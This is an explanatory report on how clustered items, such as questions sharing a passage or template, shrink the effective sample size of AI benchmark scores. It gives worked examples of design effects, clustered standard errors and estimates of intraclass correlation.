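# Effective sample size in AI evaluations and interpretability: how correlated data make results look more certain than they are

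## Why a thousand observations can carry the information of a hundred

Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an estimate the same precision as the observations actually collected. It equals the actual sample size when the observations are independent, but it is usually smaller when they fall into groups that share an origin and so tend to be similar, like the test scores of pupils in one classroom. Statisticians call these groups clusters, and treating clustered data as independent usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

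Data about AI systems are full of clusters. An evaluation, or benchmark, scores a language model on a list of questions, tasks or prompts, which this report calls items. Benchmarks often include several items about one passage, or many made from one template (a fixed wording with slots for names and numbers), and items that share a passage or template form a cluster. Data in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, are clustered too. An activation is the vector of numbers inside the network at one layer and one token position, where a token is a word or part of one. A probe is a simple classifier or direction used to detect a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A few documents can supply a great many activations, and activations at neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent.

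### One score, if the items were independent

An author might build a benchmark of 1,000 arithmetic problems by writing 100 templates and making ten problems from each. The ten problems from one template might all be about the total price of some pencils, differing only in the number of pencils and the price of each. A model that answers 700 problems correctly has an accuracy of 70%.

The 1,000 problems matter as a sample of all the problems the author might have written in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its treatment of AI evaluation on this idea. It assumes that the items are drawn at random from an unseen, infinite population, and that the quantity to estimate is the model's average score over that population. Another draw of 1,000 problems might have produced a score of 69% or 72%. The standard error is the typical size of this scatter, or more exactly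 the standard deviation of the score over imaginary repetitions of the draw. Its square is the variance of the score.

For n independent right-or-wrong items and an accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 items and 70% accuracy, that is √(0.21/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, because 95% of a normal curve lies within that distance of its centre, so the model's score is 70% ± 2.8 points. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the population's value. The method's coverage is the share that actually do.

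A significance test uses the same arithmetic. Suppose the developer has advertised an accuracy of 74%. That claim is the null hypothesis, and a test at the 5% level rejects it if the observed score is more than 1.96 standard errors away. The observed score is 4 points away, or 2.8 standard errors, so the test rejects the claim. When a null hypothesis is true, such a test still rejects it 5% of the time by chance, which is called the false-positive rate.

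All of this assumes that the observations are independent, but questions from the same template are not. A model that misreads the pencil problem once will probably misread it again.

### What correlation does to the variance

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the arithmetic benchmark and overall accuracy is 70%. A model then has a 79% chance of solving a problem if it solved another from the same template, and a 49% chance if it failed the other.

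Equivalently, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, a definition that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses for texts that share an author. A single right-or-wrong score has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With ρ = 0.3, 30% of that variance, or 0.063, lies between templates, so the model's underlying accuracy varies from template to template with a standard deviation of √0.063 ≈ 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The model gets almost everything right on some templates and does poorly on others, which does not seem unreasonable for templated problems.

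The effect on the standard error takes only a few lines of algebra, which Maurice Kendall, the project director of the World Fertility Survey, sets out in the foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* by Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975). The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A cluster of m items, each with variance σ², contributes m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρσ². Hence:

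variance of one cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Different templates are independent of each other, so the totals of G clusters simply add their variances. The mean score is the grand total divided by n = Gm, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance the estimate would have if all observations were independent. The bracket is the design effect, which is the estimate's true variance divided by that independent variance. In the example, each template contributes ten variances and ninety covariances, and each covariance is 0.3 times a variance. The total is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 variances, compared with 10 for independent items, so the design effect is 3.7.

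*Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, defines the effective sample size as the actual number of observations divided by the design effect. Here it is 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, 1.92, so it rises from 1.45 to 2.8 percentage points, and the confidence interval widens from ±2.8 to ±5.5 points. The estimate stays at 70%, but the interval now runs from 64.5% to 75.5%. It therefore includes the advertised 74%, which the naive test had rejected with some confidence.

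(The figures are realistic. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that also has clusters of ten, because each problem appears in many languages, Miller measured a corrected standard error 1.88 times the naive one.)

If ρ = 0, the bracket equals 1 and the templates make no difference to the variance. If ρ = 1, the bracket equals m, and the effective sample size falls to n/m, the number of clusters. The model then gets all ten pencil problems right or all ten wrong, so nine of them are redundant and the thousand observations carry the information of a hundred. Kalton and colleagues give a real example from household surveys that ask about access to a clinic in the village. Either everyone in the village has access or nobody does, so a second interview there adds nothing on that question. Other variables, such as age and sex, have a ρ near zero in the same villages. Because ρ depends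 on both the measurement and the kind of cluster, the same benchmark can have a different ρ for each model and each metric.

### The ceiling on adding more items

The obvious response to a wide interval is to generate more problems, and with templates this costs almost nothing. It also achieves almost nothing. Written out, the effective sample size is

Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = G / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

and as m grows, the term (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero. What remains is G/ρ. However many items each cluster holds, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by the intraclass correlation. With 100 templates and ρ = 0.3 the ceiling is 333. Ten problems per template already give 270. Doubling to twenty gives 299, and a hundred per template, 10,000 problems in all, gives 326.

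Spreading the problems over more templates raises the effective sample size. If the author had spread the same 1,000 problems over 200 templates, the effective sample size would be 455, and over 500 templates it would be 769. With one problem per template it would be the full 1,000, because the independence assumption holds when each cluster has a single member and the clusters are independent (Lai and Kwok, 2015).

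*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) distinguishes two consequences of clustering. The data are less informative, and the usual standard error formula does not account for the loss. A clustered standard error corrects the formula by allowing for correlation within clusters, but only data from more sources can make up for the lost information.

The simple design effect assumes, among other things, that clusters are of equal size. When sizes vary a lot, large clusters increase the design effect more than the average size suggests, so Kalton and colleagues replace m with a weighted average, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For five clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40, the plain average is 20 and the weighted average is 26. At ρ = 0.05, using the weighted average raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25.

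The formula also treats every pair within a cluster as equally correlated. This suits problems from one template, whose order is arbitrary, better than it suits a sequence. Cameron and Miller note that for repeated yearly measurements, where the correlation fades as the years move apart, the inflation is still present but smaller.

### From a small standard error to false alarms

A standard error that is too small misleads anyone who uses it to decide whether a result is real. The design effect alone determines how much, at least when the sample has enough clusters for the normal approximation to hold.

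If the design effect is D, the true standard error is √D times the naive one. The naive test rejects when the observed score lies more than 1.96 naive standard errors from the value under test, which is only 1.96/√D true standard errors. With D = 2, the cutoff is 1.96/1.41 = 1.39 true standard errors. About 8.3% of a normal distribution lies beyond 1.39 on each side, so the risk of a false alarm is about 17% rather than the 5% the researcher believes it to be.

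| Design effect | True standard error ÷ naive | Real cutoff, in true standard errors | False-positive rate of a "5%" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 17% |
| 3.7 (the worked example) | 1.92 | 1.02 | 31% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 33% |
| 9.3 | 3.05 | 0.64 | 52% |

Miller's figures imply a design effect of 9.3 for the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP. At that value, when the null hypothesis is true, the naive test would raise a false alarm slightly more than half the time. A confidence interval's coverage is one minus the false-alarm rate of the corresponding test. In the worked example, the naive "95%" interval contains the population's accuracy 69% of the time.

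Ignoring correlation can also cause an error so small that few readers would change their minds about a result. Anglin simulated people who each wrote roughly three texts, with ρ near 0.1, and computed 95% intervals for a classifier's performance with a resampling method that ignored authorship. The intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time. The formula gives a design effect of 1.2, which predicts coverage just under 93%.

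### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians met the problem first because they deliberately collected correlated data. Interviewing twenty households in one village is much cheaper than interviewing one household in each of twenty villages, but a survey organisation needs to know how much precision it loses by doing so. According to Kalton and colleagues, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965. Kish reached his formula for design effects by intuition. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri later supplied a formal statistical model for it in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999).

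Kish and colleagues computed design effects for some thirty to forty variables in each of eight fertility surveys from five countries. In such surveys ρ usually falls between zero and 0.2, but with clusters of 50 even a ρ of 0.10 produces a design effect of 5.9. They advised carrying ρ from one study to the next rather than the design effect, because the design effect changes with cluster size while ρ is fairly stable. The advice also applies to benchmarks. Someone who runs only 200 of the 1,000 arithmetic problems, two from each template, faces a design effect of 1.3 instead of 3.7. Those 200 problems have an effective sample size of 154, more than half that of the full set with a fifth as many problems.

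Ecologists call this problem pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert (1984), *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Hurlbert imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake than at ten. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a month later finds a significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. No formula can correct for this, because with only one cluster (here, a spot) per depth, the data can't be used to estimate how much spots at the same depth vary.

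Hurlbert reviewed 176 published field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle grant that the idea drew attention to important concerns, but complain that it had received very little critical analysis despite its strong influence on which papers journals accept. The variance formula follows from algebra and does not depend on whether one accepts the doctrine of pseudoreplication.

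Economists encountered clustering in regressions that combine individual and group data. To study how a state's labour market affects wages, a researcher might attach the state's employment figures to each worker's record. The data set then has thousands of rows, but workers in the same state all share the same employment figures. Brent Moulton examined the consequences in *Random group effects and the precision of regression estimates* (1986) and gave the best-known demonstration in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables* (1990). Cameron and Miller work through the numbers for 18,946 workers in 49 states, or about 387 per state, with a within-state correlation of only 0.032. The design effect is 1 + 386 × 0.032, or about 13.3, so the naive standard errors were too small by a factor of 3.7. By the calculation behind the table above, a 5% test on such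 data rejects a true null 59% of the time. With ten workers per state, the same correlation would have produced a design effect of only 1.3, so a small ρ can't be judged harmless without knowing the cluster size.

Moulton also added state-level variables with no plausible bearing on wages, such as newspaper circulation, and a column of random numbers. Some of these, including the random numbers, came out statistically significant. *Clustering Standard Errors or Modeling Multilevel Data?* (Cheah, 2009) shows that Moulton's correction and the survey statisticians' design effect are the same formula. It also repeats the exercise with 81,588 workers, drawing the random state numbers 1,000 times. They came out significant far more often in the naive test than in a test with clustered standard errors. When Cheah discarded workers at random, down to a fifth of the data, the naive test's false-positive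 rate fell towards that of the clustered test, because there were fewer workers per state to count as independent. The clustered test still gave false positives about 25% of the time, in a regression with about fifty states and more than a dozen other state-level variables.

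## Deciding what counts as one independent observation

To use the design effect formula, an analyst must first decide how to group the data into clusters. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 tasks, and in each one a model has to fix a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The analyst could treat these tasks as 500 independent observations, as 12 (one per project), or as not a sample at all.

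The choice should begin with the claim that someone wants the score to support. The researcher states the claim, names the population it is about, asks what the benchmark's author drew independently from that population, and clusters at that level. Suppose a model fixes half of the tasks:

- "It fixes half of these 500 tasks." The population is the list itself. The author drew nothing from it, so there is no sampling error.
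- "It would fix about half of the issues in these 12 projects." If the author picked issues at random within the projects, each task is one observation, and the naive standard error of 2.2 percentage points is about right.
- "It would fix about half of the issues in Python projects." The projects are now the draw, and there are only 12. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that for a typical system 3.4% of the variance in outcomes lies between projects. At an average of 42 tasks per project, that gives a design effect of 2.4 and a standard error of 3.5 points. The true figure is higher, because the projects differ greatly in size.

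### Is a benchmark a sample at all?

Some researchers hold that a benchmark is a fixed list and that a score on the whole list has no sampling error. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, uses the standard formula for sampling from a finite list. If an auditor scores a random n of the N items, the variance of the mean is (1 − n/N) × s²/n, where s² is the variance of the item scores. A model that gets 70% on a random 200 of 1,000 items has a standard error of 2.9 points as an estimate of its score on the full list. Once the auditor has scored all 1,000, the standard error is zero. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on language models that screen abstracts for literature reviews, likewise calls sampling error "meaningless" when a researcher has the right answer and the model's answer for every abstract in a review, because those abstracts are the whole population.

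The only uncertainty left is the model's randomness. Most models generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on another run.

Miller, by contrast, treats the items as a draw and writes the score on an item as x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that item over many runs and ε is the luck of one run. For n independent items:

variance of the mean = [Var(x) + average Var(ε)] / n

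The formula includes Var(x) because another draw would have produced easier or harder items. If we treat the items as a fixed list, they never change, so Var(x) drops out.

The two views can disagree completely. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, so the standard error is zero on the fixed-list view. For 1,000 problems, the naive formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points, all of it from Var(x).

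Real evaluations come close to this extreme. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers 14 systems that attempted 99 coding problems five times each, and about 74% of the variance in a typical system's results lay between problems. If an analyst pools a system's 495 runs and treats them as independent, the resulting interval is 2.05 times too narrow for estimating performance on new problems, because five attempts at one problem are nearly the same observation. The same interval is 1.96 times too wide for estimating performance on those 99 problems, because pooling treats the stable differences in difficulty as noise.

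The two calculations are mathematically compatible. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) explains that one takes the existing list as fixed, while the other allows for the lists that chance might have produced. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, calls the quantities they estimate benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, respectively. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

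The fixed-list view supports claims such as "model A scored higher than model B on this benchmark" or "this model passes our bank of 500 certification questions". Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that on this view the gap between two models is a fixed quantity, so no hypothesis test is needed. Claims that a model is better at mathematics, or that a training method improves reasoning, are about problems outside the list, so they need the sampled view. *LLM4SCREENLIT* also accepts confidence intervals when asking whether one model generally outperforms another.

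A weakness of the sampled view is that hardly anyone draws benchmark items at random. Authors write them, copy them from exams and throw out the ones that seem too easy. Miller calls the population hypothetical, and a critic could fairly reply that the standard error is then hypothetical too. But without a population, researchers can't make claims about unseen problems, and those claims are usually the reason for running the benchmark. It seems best to treat the standard error as a minimum, because it accounts for chance in which items were drawn but not for the possibility that the author drew them from the wrong population.

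### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a language from a test of a few words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies Clark's point to claims about GPT-4, retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. An experimenter who wants to know whether nouns score higher than verbs on some language task picks some of each at random, recruits participants and finds that nouns score significantly higher. Another experimenter runs the same study with different words and finds that verbs score significantly higher.

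Both can be right about their own words. Their tests allowed for the chance that other participants would have behaved differently, but not for the chance that other words would have given different results. They treated the words as a fixed effect, as if only those particular words were of interest, when the words were really a random effect, a sample from many possible words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as sampled gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words varied little, giving false positives much less often than intended.

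This could easily happen when testing a language model on the arithmetic benchmark from the previous section. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model is better at addition or subtraction, so it writes ten templates for each and makes 100 problems from every template. With 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.3, the naive standard error of the difference is 2 points and the true one is 11. If the model is equally good at both, a laboratory using a naive 5% test will still find a significant difference 72% of the time, and a second laboratory with its own twenty templates could easily find the opposite.

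### Cluster where the sampling or the assignment was clustered

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice of clusters should depend on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned treatments to them. They reject the common practice of choosing clusters by looking for observations that resemble each other. Their framework concerns a finite population.

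Suppose an evaluator picks 500 questions at random from a bank of 100,000 that covers fifty topics. Because the evaluator drew each question separately, the topic of one gives no information about the topic of the next, and the 500 questions are 500 independent observations. Questions on the same topic tend to get similar scores, so clustering by topic would increase the standard error and make the confidence interval too wide.

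Clustering can make a confidence interval much too wide. Abadie and colleagues built an artificial population from the census records of 2.6 million Americans in 52 clusters (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). They repeatedly drew a random tenth of the people and assigned college attendance without regard to state, but let its effect on earnings differ widely between states. The unclustered standard error was within about 1% of the truth. The clustered one was 29 times too large because its formula counts differences between states as sampling error, as if only some states had been sampled, when all 52 clusters were in every sample.

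In an experiment, what counts as one independent observation depends partly on how the treatment is assigned. Suppose a researcher tests whether a hint helps a model by including the hint with every question on some passages and with no question on the others. The passages are then the clusters, even if the researcher sampled the questions one by one. If the researcher instead tosses a coin separately for each question to decide whether to include the hint, and the questions are a random sample, clustering by passage is unnecessary.

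In an earlier draft, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) put the rule more bluntly: if neither the sampling nor the assignment is clustered, the researcher should not adjust for clustering, even if the adjustment would make a large difference. They were arguing against Cameron and Miller, who describe a consensus in favour of larger clusters until there are too few of them. A principled objection to their rule comes from models like Moulton's, in which each state has its own random effect and every imagined repetition of the study draws new state effects. Under such a model, even a random sample of workers needs an adjustment for clustering by state.

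This looks like the fixed-list dispute again, one level up. An analyst can treat the 52 places in the census as fixed when drawing conclusions about only those places, but not when drawing conclusions about places in general.

The data cannot settle it either. A sample shows how much its clusters differ from each other, but not what fraction of all the relevant clusters it contains. If that fraction is q, Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is a weighted average:

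variance = q × (variance if every cluster were in the sample) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance)

Using the usual clustered standard error amounts to assuming that q is close to zero. That is reasonable for a sample of 12 Python projects out of many thousands, but much less so for a sample of ten of the twelve school subjects in a curriculum.

### Subjects are usually strata, not clusters

Survey statisticians call groups strata when the sample includes all of them by design, as when a survey interviews people in every region of a country. Clusters are groups that got into the sample by chance. The group labels in a dataset look the same in either case, but clusters usually increase the standard error, while strata usually reduce it because the differences between them no longer add variation from one sample to the next.

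Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions in each of ten school subjects. A deterministic model scores 90% in five subjects and 50% in the other five, for an average of 70%. If the subjects are treated as strata, only the variance within subjects counts. The average variance is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, so the standard error is √(0.17/1,000), or 1.3 points. If the subjects are treated as clusters, the data are effectively ten subject scores with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the standard error is 21/√10, or 6.7 points.

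| What the claim covers | What another draw would change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 questions | Nothing | 0 |
| Other questions in these ten subjects, 100 from each | The questions | 1.3 points |
| Other questions from the ten subjects pooled | The questions and the mix of subjects | 1.45 points |
| School subjects in general | The subjects | 6.7 points |

All four figures come from the same thousand answers. The last figure would need to be even larger, because ten clusters are too few for the usual formula.

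This distinction affects how many leaderboard gaps a benchmark can reliably detect. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala compared the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten and asked whether the benchmark was large enough to detect gaps of the observed size 80% of the time. It was too small for four pairs when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and for six when Kotawala clustered them by subject. Six is the right count for a claim about subjects that MMLU-Pro doesn't include. For a claim about these 14 subjects, which its designers chose deliberately, the subjects are strata and clustering overstates the uncertainty.

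Qiu recommends first fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, then labelling sources at whatever level of grouping still varies. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, groups defined by subject and difficulty looked like clusters only when the mix could change from draw to draw.

### Items with several labels

Labels are often nested. In the reading benchmark SQuAD, each question belongs to a passage and each passage to a Wikipedia article. The usual rule is to cluster at the highest level that the author sampled. If the author drew articles at random and then took several passages from each, the article is the cluster. The passage doesn't need to be a second cluster, because a standard error clustered by article already allows for any pattern of correlation within an article, including the stronger correlation between questions on the same passage. If the author instead chose a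 few articles on purpose and the claim concerns only those, the articles are strata and the passages are the clusters.

The problems in GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark, come from 250 templates at three difficulty levels. The templates come from 100 questions in an older benchmark, GSM8K. Each question has a template at two of the levels, and half of the questions also have one at the third. Clustering by template therefore counts half of the questions three times and the rest twice.

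Other labels are crossed, which means that neither contains the other. Each MGSM item belongs to one of 250 problems and one of ten languages. If P problems and L languages are both random draws, the variance of the average score has three parts:

variance of the mean = σ²(problems)/P + σ²(languages)/L + σ²(remainder)/(P × L)

Miller clusters MGSM by problem, which suits claims about these ten languages, and gets a standard error of 1.6 points. A claim about languages in general must also include the middle term, which covers variation between languages. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, that term would contribute 10/√10, or 3.2 points, and the total standard error would be about 3.6 points. Adding more problems would not reduce the 3.2 points contributed by variation between languages.

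Repeated sessions with a model create the same crossed structure when every session includes every item. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analyzing such data with a regression that has separate random effects for sessions and items. Prompt wording can be a crossed label too.

### Clusters that nobody has labelled

Many benchmarks come with no record of which items share an origin. The most reliable way to find out is to trace each item's source through file names, web addresses, exam papers, the scripts that generated the items and the older benchmarks that supplied the raw material.

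Qiu's own study shows how easy it is to miss links between observations. To estimate ρ on some GSM-Symbolic templates and check the resulting predictions on others, Qiu divided the templates at random within each difficulty level. No template appeared in both parts, but many original questions did, because templates at different levels can come from the same question. The part used for estimation drew on roughly 35 original questions, and in each of 20 random divisions, between 28 and 37 questions also appeared in the other part. Qiu then divided the data again by original question. For the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, ρ barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, it fell from 0.42 to 0.28, although part of that fall may have come from having fewer distinct questions to estimate it from.

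Without provenance, the fallback is a search for near-duplicates. The researcher measures the similarity of every pair of items, links the pairs above some threshold, and treats each connected group as a cluster. One simple measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. Take four problems:

- A: A pencil costs 3 dollars. How much do 7 pencils cost?
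- B: A pencil costs 5 dollars. How much do 4 pencils cost?
- C: A notebook costs 5 dollars. How much do 4 notebooks cost?
- D: A notebook costs 5 dollars. How many can you buy with 20 dollars?

If numbers count as words, A and B share 9 of 13 words, a similarity of 0.69. B and C also score 0.69, A and C score 0.47, and C and D score 0.35. A threshold of 0.7 gives four clusters. A threshold of 0.6 gives two, because B links A to C even though the similarity between A and C is below 0.6. A threshold of 0.3 gives one.

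The number of clusters therefore depends on the threshold the researcher picks. If the threshold is too high, copies of one template stay in separate clusters and the standard error stays too small. If it is too low, everything about shopping may end up in one cluster. The clusters are then topics rather than copies of one template, and clustering on topics can repeat the mistake of treating strata as clusters. If the whole benchmark becomes one cluster, the usual clustered formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because the deviations from the overall mean sum to zero. It makes sense to read some pairs on either side of the threshold, judge whether each pair plausibly came from one source, and report the standard error at two or three thresholds.

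Word overlap also misses some copies. For example, an MGSM problem in Bengali shares little except its digits with the same problem in German. Embeddings, vectors that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning, can detect translations and paraphrases, but they also need a similarity threshold.

### The natural clusters of some well-known benchmarks

The table is a starting point for claims about new material of the same kind. The counts for DROP, RACE-H and MGSM come from Miller, those for GSM-Symbolic, SWE-bench Verified and MATH-500 from Qiu, and those for MMLU-Pro from Kotawala.

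| Benchmark | Items | Natural cluster | Clusters | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | Passage | 588 | |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | Passage | 1,045 | |
| SQuAD (reading) | Varies by version | Article, if the author sampled articles | Varies by version | Passages nested in articles |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | Original problem | 250 | Ten languages, crossed with problems |
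| GSM-Symbolic (mathematics) | 50 per template | Original GSM8K question | 100 | 250 templates nested in questions; three difficulty levels as strata |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | Repository | 12 | |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 12,032 | None obvious; search for near-duplicates | Unknown | 14 subjects as strata |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | No source labels | Unknown | 35 combinations of subject and level as strata |

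## Computing the uncertainty of one benchmark score

The choice of clusters changes the standard error but not the model's score, which is still the average over all the items. An analyst can calculate the clustered standard error directly from the item scores, derive it from an estimate of ρ, or estimate it by resampling. For a plain average, these methods should give nearly the same number, and a large disagreement usually means that one of the inputs is wrong.

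### Miller's formula by hand

Miller starts from the naive standard error and adds a correction for every pair of items in the same cluster. Write s for the score on an item and s̄ for the average over all n items, so that s − s̄ is the item's deviation from the average. Then:

clustered SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × [sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster]

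The products in the bracket are the cross-terms. A cross-term is positive when the model did better than its average score on both items or worse on both, and negative when it did better on one and worse on the other. Pairs of items from different clusters don't appear because the formula assumes clusters are independent.

For example, a reading test might have three passages with four questions on each. A model gets all four questions right on passage A, three on B and one on C. Its average score is 8/12, or 2/3, so each right answer deviates from the average by +1/3 and each wrong answer by −2/3.

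For the naive part, the squared deviations are 1/9 for each of the eight right answers and 4/9 for each of the four wrong answers, which sum to 24/9. Dividing by n² = 144 gives a variance of 0.0185 and a naive standard error of 13.6 percentage points.

The cross-terms come passage by passage:

- Passage A has twelve ordered pairs of right answers, each with a product of 1/9, for a total of 12/9.
- Passage B has six ordered pairs of right answers, worth 6/9, and six that combine a right answer with the wrong one, worth −12/9. The total is −6/9.
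- Passage C has six ordered pairs of wrong answers, worth 24/9, and six mixed pairs, worth −12/9. The total is 12/9.

The cross terms within passages sum to 18/9, or 2, which adds 2/144, or 0.0139, to the variance. The clustered variance is 0.0324 and the clustered standard error is 18.0 points. A shortcut is to add up the deviations within each passage, square the three sums and add the squares. That gives (4/3)² + (1/3)² + (−5/3)² = 42/9, which equals 24/9 + 18/9.

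(Miller's main formula divides the naive part by n(n − 1) instead of n², which would make the answer 18.5 points. With thousands of items nobody would notice the difference.)

The same eight right answers could have fallen differently across the passages:

| Right answers on A, B, C | Sum of cross-terms | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 | +8 | 27.2 points |
| 4, 3, 1 | +2 | 18.0 points |
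| 4, 2, 2 | 0 | 13.6 points |
| 3, 3, 2 | −2 | 6.8 points |

The naive standard error is 13.6 points in every row. In the third row, the cross-terms cancel, so the clustered standard error is also 13.6 points. In the first row, the answers for each passage are either all correct or all incorrect, and the clustered standard error is 27.2 points, the same as the naive formula gives for three independent observations. Miller describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

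Clustering has halved the standard error in the last row, which is a little odd. This can happen for a good reason, such as when the author gave every passage the same mix of easy and hard questions. With only three passages, luck is more likely, and the formula is unreliable with so few clusters.

### Measurements on three benchmarks

Miller applied the formula to real scores of Anthropic models. The table below shows Miller's standard errors, and the effective sample sizes and values of ρ calculated from them using the design effect formula, with m as the average cluster size.

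| Benchmark | Items | Items per cluster | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.09 |

DROP and RACE-H are both reading-comprehension benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large.

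DROP and RACE-H differ in two ways that matter about equally. DROP asks five times as many questions per passage, and its questions are much more strongly correlated. Together, these differences triple DROP's standard error. The ratio would be only about 1.5 with RACE-H's small clusters and DROP's ρ, or with DROP's large clusters and RACE-H's ρ.

The difference in cluster size is a design choice, but Miller doesn't explain the difference in ρ. Perhaps a model that misreads one set of figures in a DROP passage gets several questions wrong, because the questions require counting, adding or comparing things mentioned in the passage. RACE comes from school examinations, and examiners have a reason to make each question test something different. The implied ρ for DROP is also probably a little too high, because the calculation assumes that every passage has the same number of questions.

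DROP's effective sample size is already close to its maximum. With 588 passages and ρ = 0.54, adding questions about those passages cannot raise it above about 1,090.

Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models probably gives confidence intervals that are too narrow for reading comprehension, because they ignore that several questions share a passage. The report also uses √(p(1 − p)/n) throughout, even for benchmarks that award partial credit. Partial credit makes scores less spread out than all-or-nothing marking with the same average, so the formula makes those intervals too wide. On a benchmark with both shared passages and partial credit, the two errors offset each other, but not necessarily exactly.

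### Estimating ρ from the scores

Miller's formula doesn't require an estimate of ρ. An analyst needs ρ to predict how precise a benchmark would be with a different number of items per cluster, and can also use it to check other people's calculations.

It is tempting to take the variance of the cluster averages as the variance between clusters. This is too large, because an average of four questions is partly luck. Even if all passages were equally hard for a model, its averages on them would differ. One-way analysis of variance removes the luck by comparing two quantities, for G clusters and n items:

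between-cluster mean square, B = [sum over clusters of m × (cluster average − s̄)²] / (G − 1)

within-cluster mean square, W = [sum over items of (score − its cluster's average)²] / (n − G)

W estimates the variance of single scores within a cluster. B estimates that variance plus m times the variance between clusters. So (B − W)/m estimates the variance between clusters alone, and dividing it by the total variance gives:

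ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

In the toy test, the passage averages are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which gives B = 0.583 and W = 0.167. The estimated ρ is 0.417/1.083, or 0.38, so the design effect is 2.15.

This method gives a standard error of 22.0 points, compared with 18.0 from Miller's formula. They differ because analysis of variance divides by G − 1, which is 2 here, while Miller's formula in effect divides by G, which is 3. With DROP's 588 passages, the two standard errors would differ by less than 0.1%. Estimates of ρ are also noisy when there are few clusters, and can even be negative. The last row of the earlier table gives −0.21, which most analysts would report as zero.

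When clusters differ in size, the analyst replaces m with a different value in each of two calculations. To estimate ρ, the analyst uses (n − Σm²/n)/(G − 1), which is slightly smaller than the average cluster size. To calculate the design effect, the analyst uses Kalton and colleagues' weighted average, Σm²/Σm, which is sometimes much larger than the simple average.

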